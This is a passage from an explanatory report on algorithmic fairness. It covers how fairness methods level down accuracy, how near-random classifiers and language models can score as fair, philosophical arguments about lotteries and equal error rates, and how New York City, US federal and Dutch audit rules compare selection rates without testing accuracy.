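| Better-off group did better, worse-off group did worse | 13 | 14% |

A penalty on the gap between groups produced a clear case of levelling down when tested on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise wavy hair, and the groups were men and women. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.1% in the better-off group and from 83.8% to 83.2% in the other. The benchmark's score for equalized odds, where 100 means perfect equality, rose from 82 to 94. The losses were small, so it is debatable whether this was a bad trade-off.

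However, not all 39 cases are levelling down, because some methods lowered accuracy in both groups and also widened the gap. The count also gives a loss of a tenth of a point the same weight as a loss of ten points. The ordinary model was a strong baseline because the researchers had tuned it thoroughly. Many published methods look better only because they were compared with a weaker baseline.

Random augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, performed best, although it is not a fairness method. It was the only method that improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. The accuracy gap between groups still grew slightly on five of them, so ranking methods by that gap would have counted against random augmentation despite the gains for both groups.

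Some of the highest fairness scores in the benchmark probably come from extreme thresholds. On a dataset of skin lesions, the MCDP method scored 99.6 for statistical parity and 99.5 for equalized odds, compared with 81 and 87 for the ordinary model. Its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked lesions much better than chance. But if malignant lesions were even 10 percentage points more common among older patients than younger ones, fairness gaps that small would limit J to roughly 0.1 at the threshold used. The model probably called almost every lesion harmless. Only 14% of the lesions were malignant, and *OxEnsemble* (2025), another study of medical images, warns that constant classifiers can trivially satisfy parity measures on such unbalanced data.

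These results agree with two studies from 2022. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on two collections of chest X-rays. The methods that achieved group fairness did so by making predictions worse for every group. Methods that aimed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the training data. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow and colleagues found the same pattern in other image tasks, with the largest losses in the better-off group.

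*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains why developers often reach parity by losing accuracy. A fairness criterion rarely specifies how to reach equality, so developers choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. If nobody can improve predictions for the worse-off group, the most accurate way to close the gap is often to make predictions worse for the other group. The paper names two exceptions: when developers fail to find the most accurate model, and when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently.

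Some medical models narrow the equalized odds gap with little loss of accuracy. *FAIM* tested several methods on emergency department records. An ordinary model had a gap of 0.316 and a J of 0.439. Leaving out the sensitive attributes halved the gap to 0.159 and barely changed J, which was 0.436. The study's own method reduced the gap to 0.147 with the same J. Another method, which trains the model under a fairness constraint, narrowed the gap further, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would have chosen it, even though it predicted poorly for all subgroups.

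### Tabular data: moving decisions between groups

*Software Fairness Dilemma* checked whether levelling down also happens with tabular data. It applied eight methods to 32 tasks about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. TPR fell significantly for the privileged group in 51% of the 256 method-task combinations. For the unprivileged group, it rose in 55% and fell in only 4%. The study calls this a zero-sum trade-off rather than levelling down.

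However, a method can raise TPR without predicting better, simply by accepting more people, which raises FPR too. FPR also rose in the unprivileged group in 61% of combinations. The average change in TPR minus the average change in FPR gives the average change in J. The table covers the seven methods with complete figures.

| Method | Change in J, privileged group | Change in J, unprivileged group |
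|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Reweighing | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Fair-SMOTE (balances the training data) | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| LTDD (removes biased parts of features) | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| MAAT (combines two models) | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| FairMask (replaces the recorded group) | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Only equalized odds post-processing clearly made predictions less informative for both groups. It accepted more unprivileged applicants, but most of the additional acceptances went to people who did not qualify. The trade-off was mild for the other methods, and Fair-SMOTE helped one group without hurting the other on average. Both groups started with a J of about 0.37, so even the largest of these changes left the classifiers well above the chance line. These are averages over 32 tasks, however, and could hide individual tasks where a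 classifier fell to or near the chance line.

The study also tested a correction applied only to the unprivileged group. This helped that group without taking anything from the other, and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the selection rate rose by 0.01 on average. A bank might be able to accept that increase, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not.

Levelling down can also happen outside classification. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to make the audience of certain advertisements more representative. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved results on the settlement's measures but made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The measures did not prevent this because they compare groups and don't include the total number of people who see the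 ads.

### Language models that look fair because they guess

Models that answer questions about images or text can score well on parity without any fairness correction, because they are bad at the task. Tan and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, without training it on their data. In one task, it had to decide whether a person's face was visible. CLIP was right 33.1% of the time, and faces were visible in about 33% of the images, so it did about as well as a rule that always answers "visible". It scored 98.9 for statistical parity and 98.7 for equalized odds. A version with a bias correction scored 99.8 on both and was right 33.3% of the time.

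On skin lesions, CLIP's AUC was 0.52, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ordinary trained model had an AUC of 0.88, but CLIP beat it on both fairness scores and would rank above it in a table sorted by parity.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to predict which customers would default on a credit card payment. They described each customer in words and gave the model either no examples or 16. The table compares GPT-4o-mini with conventional models trained on the full data.

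| Model | J | Average odds gap by age | Average odds gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 16 examples (average of eight methods) | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Conventional models, no correction | 0.26 | 0.047 | 0.018 |

GPT-4o-mini predicted worst but looked fairest by age, and its age gap grew when examples improved its predictions. It also had by far the largest gap by sex. It apparently guessed the positive class at similar rates for young and old customers but at different rates for men and women.

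Stronger models keep their accuracy, but their error rates can differ substantially between groups. On the income data, GPT-5 without examples had a J of 0.53, as high as conventional models trained on the data. Its average odds gap between men and women was 0.227, compared with 0.086 for the conventional models. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

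The choice of test data can also make a language model look fairer. Several earlier studies tested on samples with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners. When Li and colleagues switched from such a sample to a natural one, the average gap in selection rates rose by 138%, the TPR gap by 50% and the average odds gap by 36%. The rise in the selection-rate gap follows from the theorem, because a balanced sample makes the base rates equal. Under equalized odds, a classifier with a J of 0.5 would have no selection-rate gap on the balanced sample and a gap of 0.10 on the natural one.

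The other two increases need a different explanation, because TPR and FPR do not depend on how many positives a sample contains. Li and colleagues attribute them to the demographic skew of the natural data. Sampling error may also explain some of the increase. Each sample had 512 people, so a natural one would include only about 18 high-income women, compared with 128 in a balanced one. A TPR estimated from 18 people has a standard error of around 0.12, and random errors of that size make the measured gap between two groups larger on average.

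Refusing to answer can also hide differences. A model that declines a random share of questions shrinks every gap in its answers by that share, as overwriting does in Fairea, and a model that declines every question has no gap left. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, guards against this by including two kinds of question. In one kind, the text does not say which of two people did something, so the right answer is "can't tell". In the other, the text gives the answer. A model that always replies "can't tell" shows no stereotypes and gets every question of the first kind right, but it gets every question of the second kind wrong.

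## Whether treating everyone equally at random is fair

Classifier A is useless to the bank, but it could still be fair to the applicants. The argument against relying on equalized odds and statistical parity has three steps:

1. A random classifier with the same probability for everyone satisfies both criteria.
2. A random classifier is a bad way to decide.
3. Satisfying both criteria is therefore not enough for a good decision.

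Step 1 follows from the definitions. Step 2 depends on the decision being made. It is true at the bank, where classifier C finds 880 more good applicants than a lottery does in the same number of files. Elsewhere, even a constant classifier can be the right choice. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes a city that has to decide which houses need their lead paint removed. Missing a house may poison a child, and removal costs comparatively little, so the city's system gives every house the highest score, and nobody has a reasonable complaint. Step 3 requires only one case where step 2 is true, and the bank is one.

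However, a decision can be bad without being unfair. To show that the criteria are not enough for fairness, we would have to replace step 2 with the claim that a random classifier is sometimes unfair. That claim is less obvious, because people often use lotteries to be fair. We also can't use a random classifier to show that fairness doesn't require the criteria, because we would need a fair decision that violates them, and a random classifier satisfies both.

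The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions matters because people use the criteria in both ways. An auditor who calls a system unfair because its FPRs differ assumes that equal FPRs are necessary for fairness, while a developer who trains a model to meet a criterion and calls it fair assumes that the criterion is sufficient. Fleisher notes that researchers often call the criteria definitions, and a definition of fairness would have to be both necessary and sufficient.

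Statistical parity is not sufficient for fairness. In another of Fleisher's examples, a college's classifier accurately predicts which white applicants will graduate but picks Black applicants at random. If it selects the same share of each group, statistical parity holds, even though only white applicants benefit from having good records. Equalized odds rules this out because a random classifier and an informative one cannot have the same true and false positive rates. But it would allow the college to pick the white applicants at random too.

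### When a lottery is fair

John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) gives an influential account of why lotteries can be fair. Broome distinguishes a person's claim to a good, which exists when others owe it to them, from other reasons for giving it to them, such as its usefulness. In his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If five patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to one leaves the other four claims unsatisfied, but a lottery at least gives each patient an equal chance.

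In one of Broome's examples, someone has to go on a mission that will probably kill them. One candidate is more likely than the others to complete it, but no more likely to survive. Their greater chance of success is a reason to send them, but it does not weaken their claim to stay at home. A lottery would therefore be fairer, even if sending the most skilled candidate would be better overall.

Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, gives an example in which a fair lottery also equalizes error rates. The organisers of a caving trip have 120 places for 150 people, 50 men and 100 women, all of whom they know are short enough to go safely. The fair solution is to give everyone a 20% chance of missing out. On average, this leaves out the same share of eligible men and eligible women. Long suspects that equal FPRs seem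 fair because people think of cases like this. But the organisers already know who is eligible, whereas the bank has to estimate who will repay.

A lottery can also be reasonable when nobody can predict the outcome. If a classifier's J is zero, replacing it with a lottery loses no accuracy, and applicants can see that nobody has manipulated the result.

Another good reason to use a lottery is to collect data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out how many good applicants its classifier rejects. Suppose C marks 2,400 applicants and the bank lends to all of them. If it instead gave 240 of those places to randomly chosen applicants whom C rejects, it would lend to about 126 fewer good applicants, or 8% of the total, but it could estimate how many good applicants C misses.

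In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that a strict ranking often fails to respect everyone's claims. One concern is that many organisations may rely on the same model. All ten lenders in a city might then reject an applicant just below the threshold. If each lender instead held its own lottery with a 0.3 probability of approval, the applicant's chance of ten rejections would be only about 3%.

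This argument supports weighted lotteries more than it supports classifier A. Suppose the bank accepts 80% of the people whom B marks positive and 20% of the rest. Everyone has a chance, but TPR is 62% and FPR is 38%, so J is 0.24. The selection rate is still 5.6 percentage points higher for the experienced workers than for the young ones. If the weights reflect useful information about repayment, the theorem applies to a weighted lottery as it does to any other informative classifier.

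### When a lottery wrongs people

A lottery wrongs people when some have stronger claims than others and the organisation could find out who they are. In the earlier study of blood clots, 190 of 1,057 patients had a clot. If a hospital had 190 treatments and drew lots for them, it would treat only about 34 of the patients with clots. The other 156 could complain that the hospital ignored a test that would have helped identify them. The lottery would still satisfy equalized odds and statistical parity between any two groups of patients.

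It is less clear whether reliable borrowers have a stronger claim to a mortgage or lending to them is merely better for the bank. If it is merely better for the bank, a lottery is wasteful but not unfair. But then the case for equalized odds is weaker too, because comparing people with the same repayment outcome assumes that the outcome matters to how the bank should treat them.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari make this assumption explicit. They propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or sex. If repayment is such a feature, repayers in every group should have the same chance of a loan, as equalized odds requires. A lottery meets this requirement, but it gives people who will default the same chance as repayers. Anyone who defends equalized odds because repayment justifies different treatment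 therefore has a reason to object to the lottery.

Group criteria miss this complaint because they compare repayers only with repayers from other groups. They also miss complaints that involve no comparison at all, such as "the bank had my records and didn't read them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both kinds of complaint, but leaves open whether the non-comparative kind is about fairness or about justice more broadly. *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (Castro 2024) also looks beyond group rates, applying Broome's theory in counterfactual rather than merely statistical terms.

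Partial randomisation has problems of its own. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, list three objections to corrections that equalize error rates by deciding some people's cases at random:

- Inefficiency: the organisation throws away information it already has.
- Individual unfairness: the people whose cases it decides at random are the unlucky ones, not the ones it is least sure about.
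- Pareto sub-optimality: the better-predicted group does worse and the other group does no better, so neither group would prefer the correction.

A lottery for everyone gives each person the same chance, so it avoids the second objection, but it wastes even more information. Noriega-Campero and colleagues suggest collecting more information about people who are hard to classify, as a doctor orders more tests when a diagnosis is uncertain. They tried this on four datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households used to predict poverty. In that survey, for the same average number of questions per household, both groups had much lower error rates than under randomisation.

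### Making groups equal by making one worse off

The third objection is a version of the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it is always an improvement in at least one respect. Blinding everyone who can see would therefore be an improvement in one respect, even though it wouldn't help any blind person, and many people find this absurd. Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, under which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, so there is no reason to blind anyone.

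Equalizing odds had a similar effect in the earlier worked case, where accuracy for group 1 fell from 90% to 60% and no decision in group 2 changed. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell blame this kind of levelling down on "strict egalitarianism by default". Fairness measures record only how accuracy or outcomes are distributed, so developers can improve their scores by changing the distribution alone. Developers end up following a strict egalitarian view that nobody has argued for and that conflicts with the field's aim of helping disadvantaged groups. The paper accepts that levelling down may sometimes be justified, but finds that researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. It proposes judging systems by the harm they do to people instead.

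Some egalitarians reply that levelling down can be better in one respect and still much worse overall, so someone who values equality among other things would not blind anybody. Larry Temkin goes further and rejects the assumption that a change can be better in some respect only if it is better for someone. For example, it seems bad if wicked people have happier lives than good people, even if making the wicked less happy would help nobody. Others value equality only when it benefits someone, or care about how people treat one another rather than the distribution itself.

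Levelling down can also help the worse-off group when people compete. In the worked case, a positive mark was right 90% of the time in group 1 and 60% of the time in group 2. If the mark were a qualification, employers would have good reason to prefer holders from group 1. After the correction, the mark is right 60% of the time in both groups, so holders from group 2 can compete on equal terms. They gain from this, but the correction achieves it by making the qualification less reliable for everyone else who depends on it.

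Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is a different kind of defence, in which levelling down may be a temporary loss that leads to better predictions. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the argument does not justify a lender in accepting the loss permanently.

American law has a well-known case of levelling down. Jackson, Mississippi, had five public swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. After a federal court ruled in 1962 that segregating the city's recreational facilities was unconstitutional, the city opened its parks, golf courses and zoo to everyone, but closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld the closures by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the closures affected Black and white residents alike, and would not treat the council's motives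 as grounds for striking them down. Justice Byron White, dissenting, wrote that the closures expressed the official view that Black people were unfit to swim with white people.

Jackson's pool closures were like a constant classifier that rejects everyone. Neither Black nor white residents had access, so comparing access rates would have shown no disparity. The dissenters objected to the reason for the closures and to what the closures implied about Black residents, which no comparison of rates can detect. Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court made clear that a discriminatory purpose does matter. A bank that equalizes error rates usually has better motives than Jackson did, so the two cases are not morally alike.

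Under Broome's theory, the closures could be equal and still be wrong, because people should satisfy claims as far as possible as well as in proportion to their strength. If all residents had equal claims to use the pools, closing the pools satisfied those claims equally, but only because it satisfied none of them.

### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

To show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness, we need a fair system that violates it. Hedden (2021) gives one in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to a random room. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

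| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| FPR | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| J | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The algorithm violates statistical parity and equalized odds, even though base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Yet it does not take the rooms into account, uses the best information available and treats nobody unfairly. It makes fewer mistakes in room A only because the coins there are more predictable.

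Post-processing for equalized odds would make this algorithm worse. To match room B, the algorithm would have to predict heads for only 63% of the people in room A with a 0.75 coin, and for 30% of those with a 0.125 coin. Mistakes in room A would double from 4 to 8, with no benefit to anyone in room B.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes only that coin, whose bias could be found by tossing it many times. A court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to measure their risk, so tools like COMPAS rely on data about other people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual, so these predictions may have to meet further conditions, possibly including equalized odds.

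Fleisher answers by changing the example slightly. Suppose all the coins from one factory run have the same bias, and the labels come from tossing other coins from that run. The predictions now rely on data about other coins, but they seem just as fair. Hedden also extends the argument to real behaviour, such as repaying a loan. If we randomly assigned borrowers to two rooms, a perfectly calibrated score could have different error rates in the two rooms without being unfair to either group.

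These examples show that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but it may sometimes require them. Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't influence people's behaviour. Someone could still hold that fairness requires equal error rates between races in bail decisions.

Long makes a more direct argument against equal FPRs. A lecturer grades two sections of a course in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in both sections 20% of the Bs are wrong. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%). One of those four students complains that students in section 2 were treated unfairly.

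Long replies that the student has no reason to wish they had been in section 1, because the lecturer would have graded the paper the same way. The student can complain about the wrong grade but not about unfairness to the section. Long concludes that unequal FPRs are not enough to make a procedure unfair.

This depends on why the FPRs differ. If A papers had the same chance of a B in both sections, the expected FPRs would be equal. Two possible explanations for the difference would produce the same numbers. The A papers in section 2 may have been closer to the borderline, in which case Long is right. Or the lecturer may have read section 2's papers more suspiciously, in which case the student might well have got an A in section 1 and has a good complaint.

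Long's other main argument is that equalizing FPRs sometimes leads to absurd recommendations. Suppose a city helps defendants with a high risk of rearrest by giving them cash. If Black defendants have a higher base rate and a higher FPR, equalizing the FPRs would mean raising their threshold, so fewer of them would get the money. This is a strong objection to requiring equal FPRs everywhere, but a weaker one to requiring them only where a false positive causes serious harm, such as needless detention.

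Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of the harmless people in a community are in jail, the damage to families and neighbourhoods may be worse than the sum of the individual harms. This would justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community.

Calibration is not always necessary for fairness either, although the coin example did not rule it out as a requirement. The city that gives every house the highest score violates it, because a house with that score is more likely to contain lead paint if its owner is Black. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, also conclude that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the context. A recommendation system with uncalibrated scores can leave one group worse off, which they count as discrimination, but in other cases a lack of calibration makes no group worse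 off.

### Criteria as warning signs

Even if these criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, they may still help to detect unfairness. Hardt and colleagues presented equalized odds as a way of finding possible problems that need further scrutiny. They wrote that satisfying it does not conclusively prove fairness and that violating it does not prove unfairness.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that criteria of this kind cannot distinguish between some cases that seem to differ in fairness. The most accurate score might combine a relevant fact, such as an insurance applicant's driving record, with a fact that is informative only because it reveals the person's group, such as the language they speak at home. Or it might simply be a loan applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects whether they repay. Only the first score looks like profiling. But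 they chose numbers for which the outcome, the group and the score are related in exactly the same way in both cases, so no test that uses only those three things can tell the cases apart.

Fleisher develops the idea into a general account, on which satisfying or violating a criterion is evidence about fairness, as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence about a murder. The fingerprints are worth investigating even though an innocent person may have touched the weapon and a murderer may have worn gloves. The strength of the evidence depends on what we would expect to see if the system were fair.

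The theorem implies that when base rates differ, an informative classifier will violate at least one of the two criteria, even if it is fair. A small gap is therefore not suspicious in itself. If a system has no gap on either criterion, we should first check whether it predicts better than chance.

Evidence also loses its value if someone produces it artificially, a practice Fleisher calls news management. COMPAS could reach equal FPRs by raising white defendants' scores, but this would hide the problem without fixing it, because Black defendants who would not reoffend would be flagged just as often as before. A better response is to look for the cause of the gap, which might be poor data about one group, or policing that leads to more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others.

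### Random selection or only one criterion

Bargh and colleagues advise selecting at random when base rates differ and an organisation must satisfy both criteria. But we can also argue that if selecting at random would be wrong, as it would be for the patients with blood clots, then satisfying both criteria exactly cannot be necessary.

We can't decide between these conclusions by logic alone. Random selection is most plausible where being selected is a burden that everyone should share, as with some security searches. Dutch agencies have used it for some of their checks. Innocent people in every group then face the same chance of a search, and no group is searched at a higher rate than another. However, the searches find offenders no more often than chance.

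For loans and medical treatment, dropping one of the criteria usually makes more sense than deciding at random. Many writers drop statistical parity, since it can rule out even perfect prediction. But an organisation that doesn't trust its outcome labels may have to drop equalized odds instead, because it can't measure equalized odds without reliable labels.

The choice is this stark only if the organisation insists on exact equality. With a tolerance of 0.05 on each criterion, the bank's J could still be as high as 0.43. Bargh and colleagues also mention tackling the causes of unequal base rates. This would remove the conflict, but the organisation that runs the classifier can rarely do it.

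The recorded base rates may also be wrong. Long points out that COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending but can only be checked against rearrest, and that biased policing probably distorts the relationship between the two. If two groups actually reoffended at the same rate, an informative classifier could satisfy both criteria for reoffending and still appear to violate one of them in the arrest records. Making it satisfy both in those records would destroy useful predictions because of a difference in policing.

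## Audits and laws that compare groups without testing accuracy

Someone who audits a hiring tool or a fraud detector should be able to say whether it works better than a lottery. Several current rules require auditors only to compare the share of each group that a tool selects, and a random number generator does very well on that comparison.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that helps employers screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The audit must include a test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a greater disadvantage than another, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

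DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) turned this test into a calculation. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.) For a tool that accepts or rejects people, New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* sets a minimum of two numbers for each category of people. One is the selection rate. The other is the impact ratio:

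impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

Suppose an employer screens 8,000 applicants from two ethnic groups, with the same counts as in the bank example. A third of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 would do the job well. The table shows the bank's three classifiers and a perfect one.

| Classifier | Selection rate, group 1 | Selection rate, group 2 | Impact ratio, group 2 | J, group 1 | J, group 2 |
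|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lottery) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Perfect | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum audit covers the selection rates and the impact ratio but not J, so A and C would get the same audit results even though only C predicts anything. The perfect classifier would have the worst impact ratio.

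Many hiring tools produce scores instead of accepting or rejecting people. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. If the scores are random, about half of each category will be above the median, so the impact ratios will again be close to 1.

The law does not set a ratio that a tool must reach. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers must ensure that the audit has been done and give the required notices. No tool can therefore fail the audit, but a random number generator's published figures would look better than those of most useful tools.

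While New York City was still drafting its rules, one commenter in *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit relied solely on impact ratios. The commenter argued that nobody can evaluate bias without considering validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure, and expected "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results". The law does not limit an audit to disparate impact, so an auditor may also test whether the tool predicts job performance, but the rules do not require it.

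### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits often judge the ratios by an older federal standard, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). In the table, A and C pass this test, while B and the perfect classifier fail.

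The rule limits how informative a tool can be if the tool satisfies equalized odds. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a positive mark, TPR / FPR. Dividing both groups' selection rates by FPR gives:

impact ratio = (1 + b₂ × (L − 1)) / (1 + b₁ × (L − 1))

Here b₁ is the higher base rate and b₂ the lower. With base rates of one third and one tenth, the impact ratio is at least 0.8 only if L is at most 2.2. B narrowly fails this test because its L is 2.33. If an employer improved B so that it accepted only 10% of the unsuitable applicants, with TPR still at 70%, L would rise to 7 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53, so the better tool would look much worse. L has no upper limit if the lower base rate is at least four fifths of the higher one.

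C avoids the limit because it violates equalized odds. An employer would usually need a different threshold for each group to avoid it, and federal law has banned different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests since 1991.

A lottery can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If an employer accepts each person with probability 0.3, and each of two groups has 100 applicants, one group's selection rate will be less than four fifths of the other's about 30% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this almost never happens. Under the Guidelines, a gap this large may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

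Unlike New York's rules, the Guidelines contain a real test of prediction. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact normally has to validate it. One way is to show with data that the procedure predicts important parts of job performance, or correlates significantly with them. Another is to show that its content represents important aspects of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. A third is to show that it measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. A random number generator would fail all three, but the employer would probably never have to try, because the duty to validate normally depends on the selection rates:

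| | Similar selection rates | Much lower rate for one group |
|---|---|---|
| Tool predicts job performance | no validation expected | employer must validate it, and can |
| Tool predicts nothing | no validation expected | employer must validate it, and cannot |

The rule therefore catches some worthless tools, but not those that are equally worthless for everybody.

Agencies also check the whole hiring process for adverse impact first, and if they find none, they usually do not expect the employer to evaluate or validate each step. The Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that applicants can still sue over a single step that excludes more of one group. The ruling does not help an applicant rejected by a random step, because such a step has no disparate impact of its own.

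The Guidelines also call for employers to use the selection procedure with the smaller adverse impact when two are about equally valid. This does not require an employer to replace a working test with a lottery, because the lottery is less valid.

### What remains of the federal rules in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give lower priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

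The most detailed criticism of the Guidelines is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so pressure employers to take race into account.

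*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut, on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and the Supreme Court ruled that doing so was illegal discrimination. In this report's terms, New Haven replaced a classifier that had unequal selection rates with a constant one that promoted nobody. Whether or not the exam was good, discarding its results removed the gap in selection rates without improving anyone's assessment.

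The opinion also argues that validation is too burdensome. By its count, an employer that wants to show that a test predicts performance must meet 34 "essential" documentation requirements. It adds that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. If so, employers would in practice have to validate nearly every tool, including most worthless ones, even though the duty formally applies only after a disparity appears. But a small disparity does not usually trigger the duty, and a lottery with many applicants produces only small disparities.

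The office would replace validation with a much weaker test. It would presume that workplace requirements are job-related, and an employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Suppose a program scores CVs, predicts nothing about performance and rejects more people from one group. Under the Guidelines, the employer would need evidence of validity and would have none. Under the opinion, the employer could say that scoring CVs is a plausible way to choose staff. An openly random procedure would be harder to defend as rational, but it would not need a defence because it would have no disparate impact.

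The opinion does not amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims by private parties or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC is also moving to withdraw the Guidelines, and its proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A National Law Review summary of the EEOC's agenda gave projected dates of November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

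New York City's law takes its categories from a federal requirement that employers report their employees' race and sex each year. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending that requirement. If it ends, the city may have to define the categories itself.

### Dutch checks on risk profiling

In the Netherlands, the debate has centred on public agencies that use risk profiles to decide whom to investigate. Being selected is a burden here, but the usual comparison is almost the same as in New York. Bargh and colleagues call it "demographic population representativity", which holds when a group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population.

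They prove that this is statistical parity in another form. At the bank, young workers are 25% of applicants, 25% of the people A marks (600 of 2,400) and 25% of those C marks, but only 21% of those B marks (680 of 3,280). So A and C pass and B fails, as before.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for assessing discrimination in risk profiling applies this kind of test. When an agency uses profiling to preselect people for a detailed investigation, the framework requires a comparison of selection rates between groups to assess whether the profile discriminates indirectly. Bargh and colleagues point out that the framework recommends statistical parity directly but does not explicitly mention false positive or true positive rates. An agency that drew names at random would pass because it would select people from each group at about the same rate.

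As in the United States, effectiveness can become relevant after the groups are compared. European equality law allows a practice that disadvantages one group if it is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A profile that predicts nothing is not a suitable way to find fraud. But the agency has to justify a profile only if the comparison shows a disadvantage, so it does not have to justify one that is equally useless for every group.

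A study of student grants used the same comparison. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and DUO, the agency that pays it, checks whether they do. DUO selected students for these checks with a risk profile that used age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Students with a non-European migration background were heavily overrepresented among those the profile selected, although it did not use migration background.

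DUO stopped using the profile in 2023 and began selecting students for these checks at random. The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. Random selection removes the overrepresentation, apart from chance differences, but also removes any ability the profile had to find students who were breaking the rules. The size of that loss depends on how well the profile worked, which cannot be determined from the overrepresentation.

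Bargh and colleagues warn against reading too much into whether a model passes or fails such a comparison, since C passes despite unequal false positive rates and B fails despite equal error rates. They add that testing a model only during training is not enough, because the people an agency later applies it to may have different base rates.

### Why auditors fall back on selection rates

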